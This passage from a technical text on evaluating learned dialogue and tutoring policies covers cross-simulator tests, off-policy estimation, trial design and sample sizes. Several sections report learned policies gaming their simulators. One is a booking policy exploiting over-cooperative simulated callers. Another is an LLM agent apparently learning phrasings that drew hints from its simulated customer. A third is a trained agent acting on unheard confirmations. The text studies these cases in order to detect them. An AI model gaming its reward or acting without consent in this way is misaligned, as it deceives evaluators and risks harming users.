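When Schatzmann and colleagues ran their flight-booking study in 2005, researchers usually tested a learned policy on the same simulator they had used to train it. That amounts to testing on the training data, so it can't show whether the policy works well with callers in general or only with that simulator.

Cross-simulator evaluation adds a second simulator, B, that played no part in training. The developer runs the learned policy L and the rule R on the training simulator A and then on B, and calculates how much of the lead disappears:

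Δ = [Ĵ_A(L) − Ĵ_A(R)] − [Ĵ_B(L) − Ĵ_B(R)]

The formula includes the rule because B's users may be harder for any system to serve. Suppose the learned policy's success rate falls from 80% on A to 60% on B, while the rule's falls from 70% to 55%. The learned policy has lost 20 points, but its lead over the rule has shrunk only from 10 points to 5, so Δ is 5.

Schatzmann and colleagues trained one policy on each of their three simulators, the crude bigram model and the more elaborate Levin and Pietquin models. In testing, a call earned 25 points for each slot filled and 25 more for each one confirmed, and lost a point for every system action. The bigram policy averaged 129.9 points with its own simulator. The best of four hand-written systems averaged 108.2. With the Pietquin simulator, the bigram policy averaged only 62.9.

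The learned policy's lead of 21.7 points became a deficit of 45.3, so Δ is 67.0. But the hand-written system never ran on either simulator. Its score of 108.2 came from recorded calls with real people, so it appears in both brackets and cancels out. Δ is therefore the fall in the learned policy's own score, and the original lead compares a score from simulated callers with one from real callers. Pietquin's simulated callers don't seem to have been unusually difficult, however, because the policy trained with them scored higher there than the bigram policy did on its own simulator.

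The researchers also found the error that the bigram policy exploited. In many situations, the policy implicitly confirmed a value ("Leaving from Boston") and asked nothing else. The bigram model had learned from recordings in which callers often spoke after an implicit confirmation, so its simulated callers replied. Callers in the Pietquin model seldom reply to an implicit confirmation alone, especially if the value is right. With these callers, the policy could spend several turns waiting for an answer, losing a point each turn.

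The test exposed the bad policy in only one direction. All three policies scored about the same on the bigram simulator, so passing a test on a cruder simulator is weak evidence that a policy is sound.

A large drop can also exaggerate how poorly a policy will do with real users. In the previous section's restaurant and writing studies, the gaps between policies were much larger on fitted simulators than with people. Cross-simulator evaluation is better for deciding which policies to investigate than for predicting how badly they will do.

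### Watching success during training

A developer can repeat the cross-simulator test on copies of the policy saved throughout training. If success holds up on the training simulator but starts to fall on another, the policy is learning something in later training that doesn't carry over.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, observed this with a customer-service agent. They trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on tasks in which another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. The customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, was 0.1 in one version and 1.0 in the other. At 0.1, the customer tended to respond in much the same way each time. They then tested the agents on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with customers played by either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1.

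The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward, and sooner. Its success remained high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 did, its success on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more random customer earned less reward, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent. A developer who looked only at training reward would have picked the wrong agent and trained it for too long.

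Training and the benchmark both scored the agent by automatically checking the final state of a database, so bias in a language-model judge can't explain the divergence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves are consistent with this explanation, but they show only that something the agent learned did not transfer.

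Choosing the saved copy that does best on the second simulator inflates that copy's score there, an effect called the optimiser's curse. An unbiased estimate needs a third simulator that was not used for training or selection. Even then, a flaw that the simulators share could go undetected. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are both general models playing a customer, and both may be more patient than people are. An agent that learned to rely on that patience might do equally well with both.

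### Scoring teaching policies under several student models

Researchers who build teaching software often have several rival theories of how students learn, and can fit a simulator based on each to the same records. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes using them together before an experiment, because experiments are expensive and new ways of teaching frequently bring no improvement. Each row of the matrix is a student model, each column is a policy, and each cell contains the outcome that the model predicts for the policy. An invented example with predicted test scores could look like this:

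| Student model | Fixed order | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns each skill all at once | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Learns gradually | 58 | 69 | 63 |
| Learns gradually and forgets | 55 | 49 | 59 |

Policy A has the highest average, 63.3 against 62.7 for policy B, but it does worse than the fixed order if students forget. A cautious reader of the matrix would count one policy as better than another only if it wins in every row. Of the two, only policy B beats the fixed order by that standard, so B is the one to try with students.

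Averaging the rows can hide such disagreements. *RL Reward Design in Personal Finance*, a Stanford course project by Argento and Wu, trained tutoring policies with different rewards on three student models. On two of the models, policies trained with a reward learned from preferences taught a broader range of concepts than policies trained on quiz results. On the third, they taught a narrower range. Each of the three effects was statistically significant, but the effect pooled across the models was not (p = 0.054).

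The fractions tutor's second trial tested a policy chosen with the matrix, after a single student model had wrongly predicted a gain in the first. Several models now predicted that a simple adaptive policy would beat the baseline, but with real pupils it made no significant difference. In retrospect, the researchers found that the models had not adequately covered the considerable differences between these pupils and those in the earlier records, or the very different order of the problems.

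The models' agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because they were all fitted to data from the same pupils and much the same sequences. A fourth or fifth model fitted to those records would probably have agreed too. The strict rule can also err in the other direction, because one poor model is enough to rule out a good policy. It makes sense to discard models that fit the records badly before filling in the matrix.

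### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation does without simulated users. It estimates how a new policy would perform from records that an old one collected. The simplest form, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the old system happened to act as the new policy would. With n recorded conversations, the estimate is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the total reward in conversation i. The weight wᵢ compares how likely the two policies were to take the recorded actions. At each turn, one divides the probability that the new policy π takes the recorded action by the probability that the old policy b took it, and wᵢ is the product of these ratios over the whole conversation.

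Suppose the old booking system tossed a coin to decide whether to confirm the destination. In 100 recorded calls, it confirmed 50 times, and 40 of those calls succeeded. Of the 50 calls without confirmation, 30 succeeded. The new policy would confirm 90% of the time, so calls with confirmation get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and calls without it get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The new policy's estimated success rate, calculated without any assumptions about how callers think, is (40 × 1.8 + 30 × 0.2)/100 = 78%.

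The difficulty comes from multiplying the ratios. Suppose each call involves ten such decisions, and the new policy always makes one particular choice at each. Only one call in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 will match all ten choices by chance. A matching call has a weight of 1,024, and every other call has a weight of zero. A set of 697 calls has about an even chance of containing no match, which makes the estimated success rate zero. If it contains one match, and that call succeeded, the estimate is 1,024/697, or 147%. The method is right on average over many possible sets of records, but the estimate from any one set can be far off.

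The same problem affects less extreme policies. If the new policy picks one option with probability 0.9 at each of the ten choices, the 697 calls provide about as much information as five calls made with the new policy. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but introduces some bias and leaves most of the uncertainty.

The method also requires an old system that sometimes chose actions at random, with known probabilities, as NJFun did in its training calls. Even so, few of NJFun's training calls matched any one hand-written policy.

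Mandel and colleagues nevertheless used importance sampling to choose the learned sequence that later beat an expert's design in an educational game. Their paper, *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations*, explains that they could not build an accurate simulator because nobody understands well enough what keeps players engaged. They also judged candidate policies by how well each one generalised to new data, which guards against choosing a policy that fits only the data it learned from.

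Off-policy estimates can still be badly wrong when a policy departs from the records. In another Stanford course project, on tutoring, Bora compared policies learned offline. One algorithm changed only about 11% of a policy's choices, yet the policy's estimated value rose by 60%. The estimate increased as the policy became more deterministic. A deterministic policy that kept to choices well covered by the records was not overestimated in this way, so Bora concluded that the 60% rise came from the evaluation and not from better teaching. A disproportionately large rise in estimated value after a small change in behaviour is a useful warning.

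Schatzmann and colleagues tried a cruder check for records without random choices. For each of 643 recorded calls, they measured how closely the hand-written system's actions matched what the learned policy would have done. An action scored 1 if it was the policy's first choice, ½ if it was the second, and so on. They tested whether calls with higher average scores had also earned more reward. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy, which had failed the cross-simulator test. They treated 0.16 as not significant, although it would be significant for 643 independent calls.

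The ranking is encouraging, but the method can't separate the effect of good decisions from the effect of easy callers. Any system can move quickly with people who speak clearly, and their calls may resemble the learned policy's behavior for that reason alone. The method also can't assess an action that none of the old systems took.

### Looking at what the policy does

The most important flaw in the flight-booking study was that none of its three simulators represented how callers react to several questions at once. A real caller who hears four questions together is likely to answer only some of them, be misheard or hang up. The simulated callers were far too cooperative, and every learned policy benefited from this. They all opened by asking for all four items at once, and on average the learned policies asked for more than 90% of the missing items at each step, compared with between 24%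 and 43% for the hand-written systems. Cross-simulator evaluation missed the problem because the second simulator had the same flaw as the first.

Schatzmann and colleagues detected this exploitation by counting actions, a method that works for most systems. A developer calculates how often the learned policy takes each action in each kind of situation, then does the same for the rule-based controller and the recorded conversations. Any action that is much more common under the learned policy deserves a closer look. The developer then reads the simulated conversations with the highest rewards and asks, turn by turn, whether a person would have replied that way.

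Action counts are harder to interpret when the difference is small. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) trained a simulated tutor that could teach, quiz or review. Its simulated student never forgot. Each step cost 1 point, a correct quiz answer earned 1 point, and mastering every concept earned 500. The learned policies brought the student to full mastery in about 25 or 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Hallmark attributes the learned policies' behaviour to the reward for quiz answers and the lack of forgetting, which left reviews with no special value.

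That explanation is plausible, but the counts support it only weakly. Quizzes made up 36% to 39% of the learned policies' actions, compared with 33% for the fixed cycle. Because their sessions were shorter, the learned policies gave fewer quizzes, about 9 or 10 per session instead of 12. Most of the time they saved must have come from better timing of all three actions. The random baseline took 37.33 steps with no variation between runs, which is odd for a policy that chooses at random.

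The more serious problem, which counting actions cannot reveal, is that the simulator leaves out forgetting. Reaching mastery in 25 steps may therefore leave a real student knowing less a month later than reaching it in 37 steps would. Hallmark makes no claim about real learners. Testing whether the shortcut matters would require adding forgetting to the simulator and running the comparison again.

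Inspection also requires someone to judge whether odd behaviour is harmful, because unfamiliar behaviour is sometimes an improvement. For example, TownInfo's learned policy skipped slots that the designers' rule kept returning to, and users completed more tasks with it. Developers who rejected every policy that behaved differently from the old system would have little reason to use learning.

### Changing one feature at a time

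A developer can test a suspicious feature of the simulator by changing only that feature and checking whether the learned policy keeps its lead. In the earlier booking example, the lead disappears once about 1.1% of callers hang up at each turn.

The developer can compare this threshold with old call records. If about 4% of callers hang up at each turn, the learned policy will probably lose, but if only 0.2% do, leaving hang-ups out of the simulator does little harm. A rough estimate of the hang-up rate is enough, as long as it shows which side of the threshold real callers are on.

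Changing only one feature of a simulated user is harder when a language model plays the user, because an instruction to be vague can also change what the user wants, knows or agrees to. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the simulated customer the same and simulating a bad connection. After the customer wrote a reply, a program replaced some of its sentences with "[inaudible]", each with a set probability. The customer was not told that anything was missing.

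They tested a small language-model agent on the retail tasks in τ²-bench, before and after training with customers it could hear perfectly:

| Chance of losing each sentence | Untrained | Trained | Lead from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.7% | 53.9% | 7.2 points |
| 20% | 40.5% | 51.0% | 10.5 points |
| 40% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 9.2 points |

Both versions did worse when more sentences were missing, but the trained agent's lead did not shrink. By this measure, it had not overfitted to customers who state everything clearly.

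When the customer's "yes" to a proposed change was made inaudible, the untrained agent asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%, while the trained agent went ahead in 78%. The benchmark only checks whether the database is correct at the end, and a customer who has said "yes" wants the change anyway, so acting without hearing the answer was not penalised. A real customer might have said "no" or "wait". The researchers found this dangerous habit, which the success rate did not show, by altering the conversation and examining what the agent did as well as how often it succeeded.

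The same approach works for different kinds of user. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* tested teaching policies in simulations altered to represent stronger and weaker learners, and found that a more complex description of the student was not always better.

Developers can only vary features they have thought of, and an alteration may itself be unrealistic. Bao and colleagues point out that the agent can see from their "[inaudible]" marker that something is missing, whereas a person who leaves out a detail gives no such signal. Errors can also combine. A policy might handle impatient callers and poor speech recognition separately, yet fail when an impatient caller has to repeat everything, and testing every pair of features soon requires a large number of tests.

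### Could the result be chance?

A policy can look well adapted to its users because its algorithm happened to have good luck early on. Suppose a health app learns separately for each of 100 people, and by the end it strongly favours evening messages for 20 of them. That looks like personalisation. But an algorithm that gets a few good results in the evening will send more evening messages, even if the time of day makes no difference. Resampling estimates how often this would happen:

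1. Choose the pattern to test, in this case the number of people with a strong evening preference.
2. Use the trial's data to simulate people for whom the time of day has no effect, keeping everything else about them the same.
3. Run the same learning algorithm on these people several hundred times and count the evening preferences in each run.

If a third of the runs produce 20 or more, the pattern is not evidence of personalisation, but if only 1% do, chance is an unlikely explanation. The Oralytics toothbrushing team used this kind of test.

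The simulated people in step 2 come from a fitted model, so the test can mislead if real behaviour varies more from day to day than it does in the model. Even a good result shows only that the algorithm responded to a real pattern, not that anyone walked further or brushed for longer because of it.

Chance can just as easily produce results that look like overfitting. Before settling on inaudible sentences, Bao and colleagues tried to make simulated customers stronger or weaker by changing the size of the language model behind them. They trained one agent with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b, then tested both agents with both customers.

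| Customer in training | Epochs | Success with gpt-oss-20b | Success with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 46.1% | 44.1% |

After four epochs, each agent did better than the other with the simulated customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight epochs, the agents were level with the gpt-oss-120b customer, and the agent trained with gpt-oss-120b was 3.0 points better with the other customer. The results at four epochs alone would have suggested that the agents had overfitted to their simulators.

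Bao and colleagues drew no such conclusion. They had trained each agent only once, and the success rates had standard deviations of 2.9 to 9.5 points across three rounds of testing. In a later experiment, a trained agent succeeded 46.1% of the time in one test and 37.3% of the time in each of two repeats. Training the same design three times produced results up to 6.1 points apart.

They also compared a model with itself, which shows how much scores vary by chance. In one comparison, the two sets of results differed by 3.4 points, with a standard error of about the same size. A 3-point drop on a new simulator would therefore mean little in that setting, but the bigram policy's 67-point drop was several times its margin of error.

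### Which tests to run first

Many of these tests are cheap once the simulator exists, and a sensible order starts with the ones that make the others easier to interpret:

1. Test the finished policy several times and train it at least twice more, to find out how large a difference has to be before it means anything.
2. Count its actions, read the simulated conversations with the highest rewards, and list any replies that a person would be unlikely to give.
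3. Run the saved copies and the rule on a simulator of a different kind, preferably one fitted to different data. For teaching software, use several student models.
4. Vary the features that looked suspicious, and compare the point at which the lead disappears with whatever real records exist.
5. If the old system made some choices at random, estimate the policy's value from its records, and check how many of those records carry most of the weight.

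Resampling is appropriate after a trial, when an algorithm has learned from real users and its designers want to know whether it found real differences between those users.

A policy can pass all of these checks and still fail with real users. For example, if no system has ever asked callers four questions at once, there is no record of how they respond, so the simulator's response is a guess. Simulated users also can't show whether real callers would value the result or use the system again.

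In the Alexa trial described earlier, a difference between two policies appeared only with real users. Serban and colleagues refused to treat their policy's high score in its own training simulator as evidence that it was better, since it might have overfitted. They were reassured that it scored no higher there than a policy trained on crowd workers' ratings, which had never trained in the simulator, but a worse policy could have reached the same score by exploiting the simulator. In fact, users in the first experiment scored the simulator-trained policy higher than the other.

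A small number of real users can expose a large error in a simulator. In the booking example, the learned policy succeeds with 98% of simulated callers but only 65% of real ones. If the simulator were right, the chance of four or more failures in 20 real calls would be less than one in a thousand, whereas with a true success rate of 65% it is about 96%. Twenty calls would therefore be enough to show that the simulator is wrong, but testing whether the policy is better than the rule would take many more.

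## What does a fair trial against a rule-based controller require?

A fair trial randomly assigns users to the learned policy or to the best available rule, and gives both the same information, the same goal and similar tuning. It compares them on an outcome that neither used as its reward. It also needs about 290 users in each group to detect a rise in success from 70% to 80%, and about 3,550 in each group to detect a rise to 73%. Few of the trials described so far met all these conditions.

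### Matching the rule to the learned policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the baseline as an experimental control that can be too weak or unfairly strong. A mismatch can produce a false win for either side:

| What should match | False win for the learned policy | False win for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of design | Researchers write a naive rule just for the trial | An early prototype faces a rule that engineers have refined for years |
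| Inputs | Only the learned policy uses people's recent behaviour, as in the Fitbit trial | Only the rule receives the picture quality of each chunk, as when BBA faced Pensieve on Puffer |
| Objective | The trial counts completed game levels, which the learned policy maximised and the experts may not have | The trial measures picture quality, but the learned policy maximises bitrate |
| Tuning | The rule keeps its default settings | The learned policy is still experimenting on users, as in the German reading app |

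A company can use its existing rule as the baseline, as Facebook did. Researchers without such a rule can ask an expert to write one, using the same records that were used to train the learned policy. The rule should have access to every input the learned policy has, but it does not have to use them all. If the learned policy wins because nobody could write a sensible rule for 40 inputs, that is a real advantage of learning, but if only the learned policy had a heart-rate sensor, the sensor may explain the win.

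Tuning can matter as much as the choice of rule. On Puffer's slow connections, a hand-written streaming rule called BOLA stalled 82% more than BBA. BOLA's designers and the Puffer team suspected that its formula did not suit the site's measure of picture quality, but a version revised to fix this stalled only 12.8% less than the original. For *CausalSim* (2022), researchers then tried more than 150 settings of BOLA and BBA in a simulator fitted to Puffer's records. They put one retuned version of BOLA on the site, and BBA stalled 43% more than this version, with similar picture quality.

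Only two numbers in the rule had changed, yet a learned controller compared with the original BOLA would have seemed much better than it was. BBA kept its old settings in the second test, so its comparison with BOLA was not entirely fair either. The simulator predicted that BOLA would also beat a retuned BBA, but a conventional simulator that replayed recorded speeds predicted the opposite. A rule's designer may therefore need an accurate simulator as much as a learned policy's designer does.

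Learned baselines have the same problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that tuning could substantially improve published baselines and change their ranking. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving the baseline the same attention as the new method. Researchers can let others check this by stating a tuning budget, such as 30 test runs for each policy, and fixing all settings before the trial begins.

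### Separating adaptation from learning

A trial needs a third group with a non-adaptive policy to separate the value of adapting from the value of learning. Suppose a fixed script succeeds with 62% of users, an adaptive rule with 70% and a learned policy with 73%. The learned policy beats the script by 11 points, but the adaptive rule already beats it by 8.

The non-adaptive policy also needs to be designed well. Where a fourth group is feasible, researchers could include the best fixed policy that the data support, like the sequence that performed best in the educational game.

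LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, comes close to the three-group design. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's app, which helps people find food with less salt. Half the participants receive only the app. The others also receive notifications on a random 80% of their arrivals at a grocery store or restaurant. After two months, half of them switch to a learned policy for when to notify, while the rest stay at the random 80%.

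The learned policy can use the time of day, the weather and recent app use, and it can also send fewer notifications than the fixed rule. If it performs better, the reason could be better timing or that fewer notifications annoy users less. Adding a group that receives as many notifications as the learned policy sends, but at random times, would separate the two explanations.

### Random assignment and policies that share data

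Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in ways nobody has measured. Researchers have to decide whether to assign sessions or people to each policy. The Puffer trial randomised individual viewing sessions, which suits a controller that starts afresh each time. With a health app that learns about a person over weeks, or a menu whose layout people memorise, each person should stay on one policy, because experience with one policy would affect results with the other.

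Even with random assignment, one policy can affect the other's group if both policies learn from shared records. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied a large recommendation service that tested a new algorithm in some countries, one that favoured recently published items. In countries that kept the old algorithm, users engaged more with those items if their viewing habits overlapped with those of the test countries, apparently because the old algorithm had learned from data generated under the new one.

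Puffer's trial had a possible source of this bias. Fugu trained on downloads from every controller on the site, so its training data included choices it might never have made. Keeping each controller's data separate removes the bias but leaves less data for training. Brennan and colleagues recommend groups of equal size, so that two learning algorithms lose about the same amount of data. Equal groups do not solve the problem in a comparison with a fixed rule, because the rule needs no training data. If only 10% of users have the learned policy and it trains only on their data, it has a tenth of the data it would have after a full launch.

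### Blinding and the choice of outcome

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 recommendations for trials that give some people access to AI. Most also apply when both groups use an adaptive system. Researchers should report whether participants, staff, assessors and analysts knew which group was which. The interfaces should be identical apart from the feature under test. This is easier when comparing two policies than when comparing AI with no AI, because both policies can use the same app and message library. Engineers should also be blinded where possible, because they may otherwise fix faults in the new policy faster than faults in the old rule.

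The guidelines also recommend choosing one main outcome before the trial starts. The LowSalt4Life 2 trial measures how much sodium people eat, but its learned policy earns a reward when someone opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a shop or restaurant. Gonzalez and colleagues used app openings as a substitute because they could not measure food choices within minutes. They acknowledge that someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app, and that the policy would then send too few reminders. If app openings were the trial's main outcome, this person's result would count against the policy even though they had learned to choose low-salt food.

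The guidelines' developers have not yet tested whether following them improves research. However, the guidelines build on older standards, including those for reporting medical trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* is the latest version of the most widely used checklist for such reports, first published in 1996.

### Novelty, drift and subgroups

People may read messages in the first week because the messages are new, which could be why the learned policy's lead shrank in the second month of the Fitbit trial. If existing users already know the rule, moving half of them to a learned policy also compares something new with something familiar. Recruiting new users avoids this mismatch. Otherwise, the trial has to run until the novelty wears off, with the period for the main analysis chosen in advance.

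Users can change between trials. When *CausalSim* tested its retuned version of BOLA, BBA's picture quality differed from its level in the earlier trial. The paper concluded that the viewers or their connections had changed, and compared only controllers that had run at the same time. A company that replaces a rule in March and compares April with February cannot separate the new policy's effect from such changes.

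A learned policy may also change during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that earlier standards for medical trials of AI assumed the system would stay the same. Researchers usually deal with this by using one version of the system throughout. If the policy learns from the participants, they can instead keep the learning procedure constant and record every update. The result then applies to the whole procedure, including the policy's early mistakes.

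An average effect can hide a benefit for some users and harm to others. But testing whether a policy helps beginners more than experts takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps on average, if the difference between the subgroups is as large as the average effect. Each subgroup contains half the participants, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, the trial needs about 16 times as many people.

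Researchers should therefore choose a few subgroups in advance and define them by something the policies cannot influence, such as test scores before the course. "People who kept the app for a month" would be a poor choice, because an annoying policy may drive away the people it serves worst.

### How many users?

A trial has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a difference of the expected size exists. At the usual 5% significance level, if the two policies succeed with shares p and q of users, the number of people required in each group is about

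n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. Comparing 70% with 80% takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 people. Comparing 70% with 73% takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.197) / 0.0009, or about 3,550, which is 12 times as many people for a difference less than a third as large.

The required sample size helps to explain why researchers choose weak baselines. In the example with three groups, about 280 people per group would be enough to show that the learned policy (73%) beats the fixed script (62%). Comparing the learned policy with the adaptive rule (70%) is more useful, but it would take 3,550 people per group.

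The formula gives a number of people, not calls. If one person's calls resemble one another, each extra call adds less information than a call from a new person. With six calls per person and a correlation of 0.2 between the same person's calls, the variance doubles (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2), so a trial that would need 290 independent calls per group needs 580 calls per group, from about 97 people.

The 2026 guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, with possible exceptions for replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. In the first example, the stricter level raises the required sample size by about 70%, from 290 to 490 people per group.

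Published trials are often too small to reliably detect the differences they report. The Fitbit trial analysed about 1,900 people per group. Based on its reported margin of error, it would have needed about 5,500 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 135 steps over the rule in the second month. *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps* reports that each half of the LowSalt4Life 2 trial has 200 people. The comparison between fixed and learned notifications therefore has at most about 100 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. For its main question, whether notifications help at all, the trial can detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

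### Why rare stalls require so much data

Yan and colleagues estimated that it takes about two stream-years of video to reliably distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. That is about 97,000 streams of the average length in their main experiment. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of 3% to 25%, based on recorded traces or on real tests lasting hours or days.

One reason is that few streams stall. Suppose 4% of streams stall, all for the same length of time. Detecting a 15% difference in average stall time would then take about 17,000 streams per controller. If instead nine in ten of the stalling streams stall for one second and the tenth stalls for 30 seconds, the trial would need about 104,000 streams per controller. The average then depends mostly on the 0.4% of streams with long stalls, and one controller can get more of them by chance. Statisticians call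 a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, extreme values have this much influence.

Two stream-years is a lot of data for a university project. Puffer averaged about 60 viewers at a time, so collecting it took 12 days of the site's entire traffic. Yan and colleagues put YouTube's average at more than 60 million simultaneous streams, which would produce two stream-years in about one second. At that scale, chance matters much less, and bias in the comparison becomes the greater danger because even a biased result will look very precise.

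### When no difference appears

If 100 people try each policy and 70 succeed with each, the difference in success rates is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −13 to +13 points. The learned policy could still be much better or much worse than the rule-based one, so the trial is too small to show that they are equivalent.

A non-inferiority test checks whether one policy is at most slightly worse than another. Suppose a company would accept a success rate up to 5 percentage points lower in return for a policy that is cheaper to run, and it sets this margin before the trial. The cheaper policy passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates (the cheaper policy's minus the other's) lies above −5 points. If both policies have a true success rate of 70%, the test needs about 1,320 people per group for 80% power. An equivalence test is stricter because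 the whole interval has to lie between −5 and +5 points.

Either the rule or the learned policy can need fewer resources. A company that already has a rule might test whether it is non-inferior to a learned policy, and keep it if so. The US Department of Veterans Affairs funded a trial with the opposite aim, to show that a learned policy relieved chronic back pain as well as a fixed schedule of therapy while using less of the therapists' time. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* describes a plan to assign 320 patients either to ten telephone therapy sessions or to the learned policy, which learns from daily step counts and adjusts the amount and type of support. Because the baseline was a fixed schedule, the trial cannot show whether a simple rule, such as ending therapy early for patients who have recovered, would save as much time.

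Similar results are not enough to pass a non-inferiority test. *Guided internet-based treatment for anxiety and depression in Norwegian primary care* reports that an online treatment took less therapist time and had comparable results on several measures, but the trial did not establish non-inferiority on its main outcomes.

Researchers have to set the margin first. Otherwise, if they hoped for a clear win and didn't get one, they could pick a margin that their results satisfy. The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is meant to replace the agency's older advice on choosing margins and switching between the two kinds of test. Consultation on the draft closed in May 2026.

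### Cost, auditability and rare harm

A small gain may not justify the cost of maintaining a learned policy. Fugu's daily retraining took about six hours on a 48-core server and brought no measurable benefit. Gonzalez and colleagues updated their notification policy every two months, partly because monthly updates for every participant would have cost too much. They also had to make sure the statistical model would always produce an answer unsupervised. A trial can record computing costs, staff hours and failures for both policies.

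A fair trial should then compare the extra cost with the extra benefit. *An Adaptive Telephone Coaching Intervention* made this comparison for a rule that offered coaching to people who were losing little weight in an online programme. Compared with no coaching, a short course cost $50 for each additional kilogram lost and a longer course cost $93. But the longer course cost $102 more per person than the short one and added only about half a kilogram of weight loss, so each additional kilogram cost roughly $204, more than twice the $93 figure. The cost of a learned policy should likewise be compared with the best rule rather than with no intervention.

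Auditability is harder to measure. Facebook's engineers could read the formula that replaced their neural network, but a readable policy does not guarantee that people can find its mistakes. A trial could give engineers a sample of bad decisions from each policy and record how often they find the cause, how long it takes and whether their fixes create new problems. A rule with hundreds of exceptions might be no easier to debug than a neural network.

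The average is a poor guide to harm. The 2026 guidelines recommend reporting all important harms in each group, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, and watching for unequal dropout as a warning sign. Even a large trial can miss rare but serious failures. If none of 3,550 people has one, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,550 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would be about 845 people in a service with a million users. Developers therefore also need tests that deliberately create dangerous situations, and limits that the policy cannot override. For a simple rule like BBA, they can sometimes work out the worst case directly.

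## Which training methods help a learned policy carry over to real users?

A telephone system that learned from 1,000 calls with real people succeeded in 96.8% of its test calls, compared with 93.5% for a version trained on 10,000 simulated calls. But the first callers get poor service while the system learns. Developers can instead train with more varied or more realistic simulated users, although most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests on other simulated users. They can also limit what the algorithm learns and leave the riskiest decisions to rules.

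### Varying the simulated users

A developer who doesn't know how often real callers hang up can avoid relying on a single guess. With randomised user parameters, the simulator draws new values for every simulated caller, such as how patient they are and how much they volunteer. If ξ is one set of values and D is the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

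maximise over π: E_{ξ∼D} [ Ĵ_ξ(π) ]

The policy can't observe ξ directly, so it has to infer the kind of caller from the conversation. The broadband-support policy learned to do this from a mix of simulated novices and experts.

Worst-case optimisation looks for the policy that does best with whichever type of caller it serves worst. Here Ξ is the set of types that the developer considers possible:

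maximise over π: min_{ξ∈Ξ} Ĵ_ξ(π)

The two methods can choose differently. The table gives the average points per call for the long and short policies from the earlier booking example, and for a system that hangs up immediately:

| Callers' chance of hanging up at each turn | Long policy | Short policy | Hang up immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.6 | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 7.9 | −1.0 |
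| 50% | −1.9 | −1.4 | −1.0 |

If the simulator mixes callers from the first two rows, the short policy has the higher average score once more than about 27% of callers come from the second row. Worst-case optimisation selects the short policy whatever the mix, which loses 0.6 points per call if real callers never hang up. If the developer adds callers from the third row, however, worst-case optimisation selects a policy of hanging up on everyone. The range of simulated user types therefore has to be realistic, and real call records are the best guide to which types to include.

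Neither method can make up for behaviour that the simulator omits, but even varied wording can help. Zeng and colleagues found this when they made a simulated customer's replies more random.

More varied training may also have a drawback. *Physics of RL* suggests, based on a toy mathematical model, that more diverse training makes the trained model more likely to reason about how to earn reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring the training pressures that lead to such traits.

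### Does practice with missing information help?

Bao and colleagues, who tested agents with customers whose sentences were sometimes inaudible, also trained agents with such customers. They used retail tasks from τ²-bench and a second benchmark, ToolWOZ, in which the agent books restaurants, hotels and trains. The table shows success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Sentences missing in training | Retail, none missing | Retail, 40% missing | Bookings, none missing | Bookings, 40% missing |
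|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
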